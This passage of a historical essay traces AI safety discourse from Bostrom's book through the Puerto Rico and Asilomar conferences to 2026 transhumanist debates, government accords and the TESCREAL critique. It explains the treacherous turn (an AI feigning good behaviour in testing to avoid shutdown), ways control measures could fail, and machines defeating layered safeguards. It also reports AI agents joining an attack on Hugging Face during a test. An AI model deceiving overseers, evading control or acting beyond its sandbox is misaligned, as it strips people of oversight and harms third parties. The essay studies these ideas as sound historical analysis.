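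How much the introduction is to blame depends on whether the race was avoidable. Mallaby leans towards thinking it was not. If so, DeepMind's investors probably did little harm and may have put some cautious people near the front. The LessWrong reviewer disagrees, and points out that states have agreed to limit nuclear weapons even when they were more hostile to each other than America and China are now. He thinks Musk and Altman started the race for reasons that had little to do with China. If he is right, the money that helped DeepMind to an early lead also helped cause the competition its founders had hoped to avoid.

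Hassabis now worries about that competition. In a conversation published by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he spoke of "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history, warned of a race to the bottom among AI companies and called for regulation that could keep up with them. He also said people would look back on the present as "the foothills of the singularity". Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that two months later he stopped running DeepMind day to day and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist.

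## 2014 to 2017: the Puerto Rico and Asilomar conferences on AI safety

The Singularity Summit, which the Singularity Institute sold in December 2012, had been open to anyone with a ticket. The next important meetings on superintelligence were private. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute gathered about 80 people in Puerto Rico and did not announce the conference until it was over. Two years later it invited about 150 to Asilomar, where the 2009 panel of AI researchers had met. Many of the guests were leading AI researchers, who had rarely come to the summits. By then they could also debate a respected book on the subject, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014).

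### Bostrom's "Superintelligence"

Oxford University Press published Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014. Few of its main ideas were new to people who had followed the earlier meetings. The intelligence explosion came from I. J. Good, and the argument about drives came from Steve Omohundro. Bostrom himself had claimed in 1998 that intelligence does not determine goals, an idea now called the orthogonality thesis. He also took a good deal from Eliezer Yudkowsky, including the proposal that a machine should work out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, Pueyo (2018) says that Bostrom and others frame the subject as a choice between a friendly superintelligence and a hostile one, and traces this framing to Yudkowsky's 2001 work.

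Bostrom put these ideas in order and added some of his own. He expressed the speed of a takeoff as a fraction:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

In Bostrom's formula, a machine's intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the machine, and recalcitrance is how hard the machine is to improve. Once the machine does most of the work itself, the effort grows with its intelligence. If recalcitrance then stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and intelligence grows by the same amount each year. Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky had been arguing about recalcitrance for years. Bostrom thought a takeoff would probably be fast. His formula made the question clearer but couldn't answer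 it, because nobody had measured recalcitrance.

Bostrom argued that a weak machine with bad goals has a reason to behave well during testing, because its makers would otherwise switch it off or change it. It can wait until it is too strong for them to do either, then act on its own goals. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn. If he was right, a long record of good behaviour in the laboratory proves little, and developers need some way to examine a machine's goals directly. He also explained how each of the proposed methods of control, such as confinement, tripwires and built-in rules, might fail.

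Bostrom avoided the word "singularity" in *Superintelligence* because, as he explained near the beginning, it had too many meanings and had picked up techno-utopian associations. This helped the book with academics, who were more comfortable citing a philosopher published by Oxford than a mailing list or an institute named after the singularity. Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014 and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

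### The invitation to Puerto Rico

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, spoke at the 2011 summit in New York. The *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* lists his talk as "The future of life: a cosmic perspective". Jaan Tallinn spoke at the same summit, and in 2014 the two men founded the Future of Life Institute with Anthony Aguirre, Meia Chita-Tegmark and Viktoriya Krakovna. It is unclear whether Tegmark and Tallinn first met in New York.

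The Future of Life Institute's first big project was a conference called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", held in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) describes the conference's goal as finding research that would increase the benefits of AI while avoiding pitfalls. Tegmark later wrote in his book *Life 3.0* that he wanted people to stop quarrelling about how worried to be and agree on work they could start at once.

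The choice of organisers made the Puerto Rico conference easier for AI researchers to accept. The eleven members of its scientific committee included Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook; Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who chaired the 2009 panel; and the three founders of DeepMind. Nobody from MIRI, the former Singularity Institute, was on the committee. Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge helped to pay for the conference.

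The organisers kept journalists out so that people would speak frankly. They cited the Chatham House rule, which normally lets participants repeat what they heard as long as they do not say who said it. Their version was stricter and required the speaker's permission to share any talk or remark. Researchers who were curious about superintelligence but feared headlines about killer robots could therefore attend safely. The drawback is that outsiders know the programme and some of the slides but little about what participants argued.

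The Future of Life Institute's participant list, *The Future of AI* (2015), contains 77 biographies. At least 11 participants worked for Google or its subsidiary DeepMind, and five worked for MIRI. The list also includes economists, lawyers, philosophers and investors. Ilya Sutskever, then at Google, co-founded OpenAI with Musk and others later that year.

### The programme, compared with the summits

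After a morning of introductory talks, the conference had four three-hour sessions, with two hours free every afternoon for discussion on the beach. The table compares the speakers and panellists on the programme with the speakers at the Singularity Summits from 2006 to 2012.

| Session | People named | Former summit speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory talks | 4 | none |
| The economic impact of AI | 7 | Hanson |
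| Creating human-level AI | 7 | Hassabis, George |
| "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" | 8 | Bostrom, Legg, Tallinn, Vinge, Yudkowsky |
| Law and ethics | 6 | none |

The programme lists 29 people, three of them twice, and eight of the 29 had spoken at a summit. Former summit speakers were also a minority among the 77 people with biographies, at 17. But they were the majority in the session on the intelligence explosion, the subject they knew best, with five speakers to three newcomers (Musk, Selman and Murray Shanahan, a professor of robotics).

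Ray Kurzweil, who had spoken at every summit, was not on the list, though he worked for Google by then. Neither was Peter Thiel, but his partner Luke Nosek and the chief scientist of their venture capital firm were. The programme had no talks about ageing, immortality or enhancing the brain, so superintelligence took up a far larger share of it than of the last summit's. One question for the session on the intelligence explosion was whether "friendly AI", Yudkowsky's phrase, was possible. The organisers used more cautious language when they addressed the public.

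### The open letter and the research agenda

The conference led to an open letter, which circulated from 11 January. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported more than 70 signatures that day. The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), later had over 8,000 signatures and eventually more than 11,000. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the best-known researchers in neural networks, as well as Stephen Hawking, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Omohundro and Neil Jacobstein of Singularity University.

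The text is short and mild. It describes steady progress in AI and large potential benefits, and recommends research to make AI "robust and beneficial", so that systems do what people want. It cites the 2009 panel as a precedent and does not use the words "singularity" or "superintelligence".

The attached agenda was more explicit. Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of Bostrom's institute drafted *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), which lists examples of useful work. Four technical questions run through it:

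- **Verification:** did the engineers build the system correctly, so that it meets its specification?
- **Validity:** is the specification right, or could a system meet it and still do harm?
- **Security:** can outsiders tamper with the system?
- **Control:** if the system turns out to be wrong, can people still correct it?

Each question applies to driverless cars as well as to superintelligence. A car might perfectly follow a badly written rule about braking, and a superintelligence might do the same with a badly written goal. A researcher who thought superintelligence was nonsense could still work on verification, and someone who feared extinction could welcome the result. But some of the problems are particular to very capable machines. The agenda's later pages discuss systems that, unlike a car, might resist a software update, as well as the possibility of an intelligence explosion.

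The signatures are therefore weak evidence that AI researchers feared superintelligence, since thousands of people were agreeing with a statement that few could reject. Followers of Yudkowsky were still encouraged. *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a post on LessWrong, called the conference a landmark and predicted another extraordinary year for "AI risk concerns going mainstream".

### Musk's $10 million

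On 15 January, ten days after the conference, Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research grants. That was about thirty times what the Singularity Institute's three main donors had given it in 2007. Musk explains in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) that "all these leading AI researchers" were saying AI safety was important, and that he agreed with them.

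Musk had been worried about AI for some time, and CSER (2015) described him as one of its advisers, so his concern did not begin with the conference. But he attended it, gave the money almost immediately afterwards, and named the researchers' support as his reason, which is good evidence that the meeting and the letter influenced when he gave and what the money was for. Most of it was for technical research, and the rest was for economics, law, ethics and policy.

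The institute invited applications worldwide. In July 2015 it chose 37 projects to fund, and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, added some money. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, a $136,000 grant was for studying how to keep AI weapons under "meaningful human control", and $1.5 million was for a centre run by Oxford and Cambridge. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) describes a grant of £1 million, roughly equal to that $1.5 million, to Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and CSER. Oxford expected the grant to make Bostrom's institute the largest in the world working on responses to machines more intelligent than people.

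Grant holders reported on their work at a workshop at Asilomar in January 2017. Of the 25 on the schedule, only Bostrom, the ethicist Wendell Wallach and Anna Salamon had spoken at a summit. At least four others had worked with MIRI or the Future of Humanity Institute, but most came from ordinary university departments. Russell and four others spoke on value learning, in which a machine infers what people want instead of following a list of rules. Others spoke on systems that recognise when they are uncertain, and on systems that modify themselves safely. Speakers at the summits had called for work like this, but the Singularity Institute could pay only a handful of people to do it.

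### Asilomar and the 23 principles

The main Asilomar conference, "Beneficial AI 2017", followed the workshop and ended on 8 January. Musk, Tallinn, the investor Alexander Tamas, the Open Philanthropy Project and an American research centre on brains and machines funded it. IIIM (2017), an Icelandic AI institute whose director attended, reports 150 participants. The conference was less secretive than the one in Puerto Rico, because the organisers posted videos of most sessions with the speakers' consent.

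*Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists 51 speakers or panellists, 11 of whom had spoken at a summit. Kurzweil returned, this time as a Google employee, and spoke between Demis Hassabis and LeCun in the session on human-level AI. Five of the nine members of the panel on the likely outcomes of superintelligence were former summit speakers, including David Chalmers. There were also new kinds of participants, from the American Civil Liberties Union, Human Rights Watch and a United Nations crime institute. Sam Altman of OpenAI was on a panel about law, and his colleague Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was on one about technical research.

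The organisers wanted to find out whether AI researchers shared a view of how to handle the technology. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how they went about it:

1. They collected opinions from published reports on AI and condensed them into a list of principles.
2. They sent the list to the participants before the conference and revised it heavily in response.
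3. Small groups at Asilomar discussed the principles, rewrote some, added others and sometimes produced competing versions.
4. All the participants then said which versions they supported, and the organisers kept only those with at least 90 per cent support.

The final list had 23 principles. If all 150 people voted, 16 objectors were enough to block a proposal, so the method favoured statements that hardly anyone would oppose. The list shows what the participants agreed on, but not how strongly they felt or what they rejected.

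The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has 23 principles, of which 5 are about research, 13 about ethics and values, and 5 about longer-term issues. Only the last two explicitly mention the old subjects of the singularity conferences. Principle 22 calls for "strict safety and control measures" on systems designed to improve or copy themselves repeatedly. Principle 23 states that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. It closely follows the "common good principle" in Bostrom's book. The other three longer-term principles address related concerns without mentioning superintelligence. They advise against assuming upper limits on what AI can do, describe advanced AI as a potentially profound change in the history of life on Earth, and call for planning against existential risks.

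Gizmodo Australia reported nearly 2,300 early endorsements of the Asilomar principles, 880 of them from robotics and AI researchers. The signers included Hawking, Musk, Kurzweil and Tallinn, as well as academics such as Bengio. The Future of Life Institute later counted 1,200 researchers and 2,342 others. California legislators included all 23 principles in a 2023 resolution, reproduced on LegiScan. The fifth principle was that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, but none of the principles were binding.

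### New words for an old worry

In 2007 Ben Goertzel called his summit talk "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity—If We Really, Really Try". Ten years later, people at Asilomar spoke of "value alignment", or giving a machine goals that match human values, where Yudkowsky had spoken of Friendly AI, but the arguments were often the same. Anca Dragan, a roboticist at Berkeley, explained that robots would not revolt but would optimise whatever people told them to, so people had to specify the right thing. Yudkowsky had been saying this for more than a decade. Dragan may have heard it from her colleague Russell, but it no longer sounded like a fringe opinion.

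The main question also changed from when superintelligence would come to what researchers could do now. Participants still discussed the older questions in specialist sessions. One panel at the 2017 workshop was called "Recursive self-improvement: fast takeoff, slow takeoff or no takeoff?"

Some researchers thought that the new wording lent respectability to a fear nobody had substantiated. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the principles but was uneasy about the one on upper limits. He said that as a scientist he could hardly defend unjustified assumptions, but that the principle seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He worried much more about lost jobs and terrorists using AI, and considered superintelligence a distraction. As his case shows, people who agree to cautious wording canappear to share the worry behind it when they do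 not.

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who had signed the 2015 letter, asked fellows of the main American AI association when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who answered, a quarter said never and about two thirds said in more than 25 years. Etzioni concluded in *MIT Technology Review* that experts did not regard superintelligence as a threat. Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, replied in the same magazine that an event can be decades away and still worth preparing for. They were right that Etzioni had asked about dates, not danger, but his poll showed that few of these researchers expected superintelligence soon.

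The organisers' side argued for precaution without claiming to have proved the danger. The 2015 agenda compared safety research to home insurance, which people buy without expecting a fire. Its argument required only that the chance of very capable machines was not negligible, and it cited the physicist Ernest Rutherford's 1933 dismissal of nuclear energy as "moonshine". Roman Yampolskiy made a similar argument from computer security, where engineers plan for the worst case. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI January 2017 Newsletter* (2017) presented the principles as goals to aspire to and material for "vigorous discussion".

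Insurance against AI risk is worthwhile only if it doesn't take too much money or attention. Musk's gift was modest, at about 1.5 per cent of what Google had paid for DeepMind. Weld's complaint was about attention, which is harder to measure. The careful wording did not prevent sensational coverage. The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015) remarked that Musk was helping to save the world, "or so he thinks".

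Pueyo took the danger seriously but objected that researchers treated it as a technical problem when it was also a political one. He imagined a world in which engineers had solved the technical part and governments left markets alone. If competition rewarded growth, as his argument assumes, it would favour the companies that kept the most money to reinvest. Companies would therefore be pushed to cut all their costs, including wages, taxes, wear on machines and payments to owners, until even the shareholders received nothing. This would happen even though the machines were doing what companies needed in order to grow. The Asilomar principles call for sharing the prosperity from AI broadly, but they do not specify who would make companies share it.

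## 2018 to 2026: present-day gatherings and the dispute over transhumanist origins

After the Puerto Rico and Asilomar conferences, AI researchers no longer needed a transhumanist meeting to discuss superintelligence. Transhumanists kept meeting, and several people who had spoken at Extro 5 in 2001 were still arguing with one another in 2026. By then presidents and diplomats were also discussing superintelligence, and critics were asking whether the subject had come from one small movement.

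### Utrecht, Istanbul and San Francisco

TransVision returned to the Netherlands on 20 and 21 January 2024. According to Live Forever Club's *Transvision Utrecht 2024* (2023), the French Association for Transhumanism and London Futurists organised the conference in Utrecht, close to Weesp, where the series had begun. At least five of the 16 announced speakers were veterans of the movement: David Pearce, James Hughes, José Luis Cordeiro, Natasha Vita-More and Anders Sandberg, who had been in Weesp. The invitation listed technology, philosophy and ethics as topics and did not single out AI, though the speakers included the founder of the Existential Risk Observatory.

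Ben Goertzel has given safety more prominence than it had at his early AGI conferences, and his newer series is called the Beneficial AGI Summit. Vita-More's Human+ AI Project mentions a summit in Istanbul and plans its own discussion with Goertzel. One of its subjects is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine starts without knowing a person's goals and learns them by working with that person. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2001 design, in which an AI treated its programmers' statements as evidence of what they meant, had a similar aim.

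In June 2025 the entrepreneur Daniel Faggella held a symposium called "Worthy Successor" in a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge. About 100 AI researchers, philosophers and technologists attended, according to a press report that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted. Faggella thinks the moral aim of advanced AI should be an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would gladly let it decide the future of life. He told the reporter that the event was "very much focused on posthuman transition" and not on AGI as a permanent tool for humanity.

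Yudkowsky held much the same view in 1998, when he put the singularity before humanity. Nick Bostrom's objection that a machine can be very powerful without having worthwhile goals still applies. Faggella avoids this objection by requiring the successor to be wise as well, but he then needs a way to check its wisdom before people hand over control. A clever machine with bad goals would have a strong reason to try to pass that check.

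### Four old acquaintances in January 2026

Humanity+, the renamed World Transhumanist Association, brought Yudkowsky, Max More, Sandberg and Vita-More together online on 9 January 2026. In *AI and Human Change*, Vita-More (2025) invited the public to an unscripted conversation that was not meant to end in agreement. Her project's website was less neutral and included arguments that Yudkowsky's metaphors were "weak foundations" and that he treated speculation as prediction.

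Ray Kurzweil opened the event in a recorded interview. *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, a June 2002 mailing-list post probably by Yudkowsky, had dismissed him as a celebrity spokesman who could not see that people might influence the singularity.

Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) compares the debate to a revival of the Extropians mailing list, with the same people discussing the same issues. The people and issues were indeed the same, but one of the four had reversed his position.

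| Speaker | Around 2001 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Careful programmers can build a benevolent superintelligence and should do it soon | If anyone builds one with anything like present methods, everyone dies |
| More | Expects a fast but continuous surge, with people taking part | Wants progress with informed risk-taking, and counts the lives lost by waiting |
| Sandberg | Speaks on friendly superintelligence at Extro 5 | Thinks the risk is real but that several imperfect safeguards may be enough |
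| Vita-More | Launches a campaign against critics of technology | Wants people and machines to adapt to each other |

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) promised a design for a benevolent AI, a project he now regards as a failure. According to the most detailed account of the debate, an unsigned summary in Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), he thinks it failed because it depended on a clean design that its makers understood, while the field built "black boxes" whose inner workings nobody can properly inspect. The summary also reports that watching how people handled these systems made him doubt that they would manage a transparent design safely.

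The Extro 5 conference listed Bill Joy among the opponents of progress because he wanted to limit research. Yudkowsky, who was on the programme, now wants a ban backed by force. When Vita-More asked about countries that cheat on it, he imagined a case in which the United States and China bomb North Korea's data centres with conventional weapons because they fear AI more than nuclear war.

Max More's views have changed much less. In a 2002 discussion with Kurzweil, he guessed that the singularity would come around the middle of the century, and certainly not before 2020. He thought a single runaway AI was possible but less likely than networks of people and computers becoming superintelligent together. He also worried about "Passive Singularitarians", who would wait for the singularity to save them and neglect their health in the meantime. His blog, *Extropic Thoughts*, lists two posts from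 2025, "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" and "The Non-Singular Singularity", whose titles suggest that he still expects a surge.

Sandberg's views shifted more gradually. The Future of Humanity Institute lists his Extro 5 talk as "Friendly Superintelligence". In *What if we succeed*, his slides for the 2013 AI conference in Beijing, he called superintelligence "very, very risky, potentially terminal" and said that giving it safe motives was a hard and understudied problem. By 2026 his views fell between Yudkowsky's and More's.

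### Where they disagreed

More's main argument was that banning AGI would also harm people, because everyone alive is dying of ageing and a ban would delay any cure AGI might find.

About 60 million people die each year, out of more than 8 billion, or roughly three quarters of 1 per cent. An assumption generous to More is that AGI would prevent all those deaths as soon as it arrived. Even so, a year's delay would save more of the people alive today than would die waiting if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about three quarters of a percentage point. On this rough calculation, a delay is easy to justify for Yudkowsky, who thinks extinction nearly certain, but difficult for anyone who thinks a ban would do little to reduce the risk.

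More also thought that only a worldwide authoritarian regime could stop AI everywhere, and he feared that such a regime would itself threaten humanity's future. Mark Miller, a senior fellow of the Foresight Institute, makes a related objection in Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks*, which describes his four-hour debate with Yudkowsky. Miller is most afraid of a single dominant superintelligence and thinks a pause would make one more likely. Whether he is right depends partly on who would break the ban. If many groups cheated, several systems might still emerge together, but a single secret project could gain a long lead over everyone who obeyed.

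More then asked why AIs with different training and different starting points should all turn against people, when some might settle for good-enough results. The usual answer, from Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper, is that very different goals can create the same need for resources and self-protection. Yudkowsky added that having many goals does not help if none is friendly to people. He said that Bill Gates wants many things but will not give you a billion dollars. Omohundro's argument would not apply to an AI that settled for modest results, but nobody in the debate knew how to ensure that a very capable AI would do so.

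Sandberg put his hopes in engineers' Swiss cheese model. Every safeguard has holes, but several layers stop most accidents because the holes rarely line up. If three independent layers each stop nine threats out of ten, only one threat in a thousand gets through. In a thousand attempts, however, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 per cent, and Sandberg conceded that the layers would eventually fail. This calculation holds only if the layers fail independently, and a superintelligence that studied all three could look for a route through every layer at once.

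How much that matters depends on the threat. Sandberg said that distributed defence works well enough against computer viruses, where companies and friendly hackers keep finding and fixing security holes, but that nuclear weapons need top-down control. He put AI somewhere between the two. He thought treaties influence governments more than people expect, but that AI is becoming more efficient, and easier to hide than a uranium enrichment plant.

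According to Stellar Moments, he also said he had nearly synthesised a biological weapon with the help of a language model. The summary gives no details, and he may have meant he had worked out the steps on paper.

Both men saw some hope in copying human brains into software. Sandberg had long favoured this slower route, and Yudkowsky suggested that a hundred "extremely paranoid" uploaded people might carefully improve one member of the group and watch for bad changes. He reasoned that many people start out friendly, whereas a young AI that says the right things may only have learned to say them. Vernor Vinge had also looked to improved humans for safety in 1993, but he grew less hopeful when he considered what kind of elite they might become.

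Max More doubted that language models would lead to superintelligence at all, saying they were running out of good training data and had done nothing truly novel. The second point was out of date by October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). Many include proofs that a computer can check, but some of the unchecked results may contain errors.

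Vita-More argued that a machine that expresses preferences may deserve moral consideration whether or not it is conscious, and that people should give some weight to what it wants. She called this "bilateral alignment". Good treatment might make a machine more cooperative if it needs people, but would do little to restrain one that does not.

Yudkowsky thought the four disagreed about facts and predictions, not values. None of them wanted machines to replace humanity, so their views differed from the theme of Faggella's symposium.

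### At the Security Council and the White House

In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy observed in *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* that public debate about extinction had faded since 2023, when more than 30,000 people signed a letter asking for a pause in AI development. People had started using AI for work and for planning children's birthday parties.

Six months later, on 23 September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the United Nations Security Council on the subject, as the Associated Press reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all...* (2026). Two days later the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. The Chinese statement called it an AI dialogue, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

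On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord is voluntary. On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026).

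There are some connections between Extro 1 and these events. Altman and Amodei both sat on panels at Asilomar in 2017, but they were already working at OpenAI by then, so their attendance does not show that the conference gave them the idea.

Farrell has better evidence for the influence of the ideas themselves. He writes that prominent people in the Biden administration expected something like Vinge's singularity soon, and that this was the main reason they denied China the most advanced AI chips. He relies on off-the-record conversations, which others cannot check, but Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, did speak publicly of AI's "potentially god-like powers". Farrell doubts that current methods will soon produce self-improving AGI.

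The timing of the autumn events suggests that they were a response to what AI systems did. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a bestselling book on extinction in September 2025. *The biggest decision yet* (Currier, 2025) reports that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said in December that humanity must decide by 2030 whether to let AI systems train themselves. Neither prevented the lull that the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy described in March. In July, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during what should have been an isolated test. The Security Council briefing and the accord followed within about ten weeks.

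Governments discussed that attack in terms of superintelligence, though they could have treated it as an ordinary matter of computer security. Their choice probably owes something to the older arguments, which had already supplied the word and the fear of losing control. The systems' progress therefore explains why officials acted in 2026 much better than it explains why they used those terms.

### The TESCREAL thesis

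Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher, think those older ideas explain much more. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, an introduction to their 2024 paper, Gebru's research institute, DAIR, asks how AGI became "a dominant goal in AI". Gebru and Torres attribute this to seven overlapping ideologies, whose initials spell TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

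Cosmism, in Goertzel's modern version, is the hope that our descendants will spread through space and re-engineer the universe. Effective altruists try to do the most good they can, using evidence and calculation. Longtermists believe that people should give great weight to everyone who may live in the far future.

In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a conversation between Torres and Gebru, Torres explains that they first used the acronym TESCREAL for convenience. Whenever they mentioned someone like Bostrom, they had to list his links to one movement after another, which made the paper unmanageable. Torres had belonged to the longtermist movement for years, and Gebru had wanted to study the influence of eugenics on AGI from the start.

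Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, describes their method. They read the writings of leading figures, collected journalists' findings about projects and their funding, and used historians' work on eugenics. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Eugenicists of the early twentieth century wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children.
2. Some of them developed transhumanism, the hope of going beyond humanity altogether. Julian Huxley, who named it in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later.
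3. The other six ideologies grew out of transhumanism or share members, donors and beliefs with it, including a belief in a coming paradise or apocalypse and a preoccupation with IQ.
4. People who hold these beliefs founded or funded the leading AGI companies, so the beliefs drive the race to build AGI.

They do not claim that everyone who works on AGI shares these beliefs. Globaia's sympathetic guide to the paper, *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, sets out much of the evidence. This evidence includes messages to the Extropians list in 1996 in which leading figures ranked races by intelligence, and other members' fears that journalists would call the movement racist. A former effective altruist described an internal scheme for scoring people that deducted points for an IQ of 100. The guide also reports that Anthropic raised $704 million in its first year, including $500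 million from companies run by the effective altruist Sam Bankman-Fried.

This is good evidence that the movements overlapped and that some members held ugly views, but weaker evidence that transhumanism descended from eugenics. When asked in 2002 what had led him to transhumanism, More mentioned the Apollo landings, Friedrich Nietzsche, Timothy Leary and about ten others, but not Huxley. The extropians might have reached similar conclusions without reading any eugenicist.

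The dispute also concerns what counts as eugenics. California forcibly sterilised people from 1909 to 1979, whereas the transhumanists of the 1990s wanted individuals to choose enhancement for themselves. Torres accepts the distinction but argues that such "liberal eugenics" would restrict freedom in practice, for instance because people who declined might find it hard to compete. That danger does not depend on any historical link between transhumanism and eugenics.

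The financial record is better evidence of who paid at the beginning than of who drives the AI race now. Open Philanthropy, an effective altruist funder, gave OpenAI $30 million. Microsoft's reported $10 billion investment was more than 300 times as large, and commercial motives explain it well enough. Globaia's timeline also dates Peter Thiel's funding of the Singularity Institute to its founding in 2000, but he did not meet Yudkowsky until 2005. This error makes the movement look more organised than it was.

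Gebru and Torres also make an argument that does not depend on transhumanist origins. Engineers test a product against the job it is meant to do, they argue, and a system meant for every possible job cannot be tested this way. In 2022 Meta withdrew the demonstration of Galactica, a model it had advertised for many kinds of scientific work, after it had produced authoritative-sounding nonsense for three days. Developers can test a general model on thousands of tasks, but they cannot list everything people will ask of it. Gebru and Torres recommend building systems with limited, well-defined purposes. They also argue that talk of extinction lets companies pose as guardians of humanity while their products harm people today and their contractors pay workers in Kenya as little as $1.32 an hour.

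### Becker's book and a study of AI safety

Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever* (2025) attacks many of the same beliefs but takes a different approach. According to Farrell's review, the book is about the idea of AI and contains little about how the technology works. Becker describes an "ideology of technological salvation", in which people need only align the AI and it will solve every other problem. He takes its followers seriously but thinks they are badly wrong about immortality, unlimited energy and life among the stars, because they ignore physical limits. He argues that facing those limits would force people back to difficult political choices.

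Physical limits are a strong objection to some of Kurzweil's and Goertzel's hopes, but a weaker one to the fear of losing control, since a machine doesn't need unlimited energy to outwit people. Farrell also raises the possibility, awkward for critics, that extravagant hopes persuaded people to pay for AI models that looked like a poor investment, whether or not the hopes were sound. Max Weber similarly thought that Calvinists' fear of damnation had helped them accumulate the capital that started modern industry.

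Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues were less interested in whether the beliefs were true than in how people came to hold them. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, study the AI safety community as an "epistemic culture", a group with its own ways of producing and accepting knowledge. They trace the origins of three ideas (effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety) and examine four ways in which the community spreads them:

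- career advice and web forums
- forecasts of AI progress
- research papers
- prize competitions

According to a summary of the research by Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, this culture combines moral convictions and claims to knowledge, and its members have spread through companies, universities and policy organisations. The four mechanisms do not include conferences, which is consistent with evidence from the 1990s that mailing lists mattered more.

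Studying a community in this way can reveal likely sources of error, such as collecting forecasts from people who chose to attend an AGI conference. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a similar point about research, arguing that people worried about existential risk escaped academia's bad habits by building their own institutions but may have lost some of its strengths. Neither work can show whether a particular claim about superintelligence is false.

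### Replies to the critics

In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan accepts that the label is useful. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it will cause deaths, yet both assume that the human mind is nothing special and that AI will largely determine the future. People who share such assumptions easily stop noticing them, but an outsider can see them, just as a medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections. Brennan objects, though, that Torres treats everyone who shares some of these premises as a believer in the whole bundle, when many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists.

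Torres answers, in the conversation with Gebru, that accelerationists and "doomers" imagine the same technological utopia and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everybody. Yudkowsky's remark in January that the four debaters differed over predictions, not values, supports this. But people who agree about this utopia and disagree about the risk can want opposite policies, and the label does not help predict whether a member will found an AI company or campaign to shut such companies down.

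The division now exists within the safety movement itself. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Max Tegmark's observation that the community has split into two camps, one of which wants to race to superintelligence "safely". The writer had stopped identifying as an effective altruist because most of the movement's money and influence seemed to be in that camp.

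AGI is itself a less uniform goal than the term "TESCREAL bundle" suggests. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart find that definitions of AGI contain incompatible values and assumptions. Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can test AGI for safety, partly because it has no agreed definition. This lack of agreement is also a reason to doubt that the people building AGI share one ideology.

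Brennan also defends longtermism against the charge that it sacrifices living people to imaginary ones. The charge has some basis, because Bostrom estimated that the universe could support 10⁵⁸ digital people, which implies that lowering the risk of extinction by one chance in 10⁴⁰ would save 10¹⁸ lives on average, far more than have ever existed. Brennan replies that longtermist philosophers mostly regard such results as paradoxes to escape from, and that people worried about AI think the danger is large and near. Someone who expects AI to cause extinction within thirty years has reason enough to act for the sake of people already alive.

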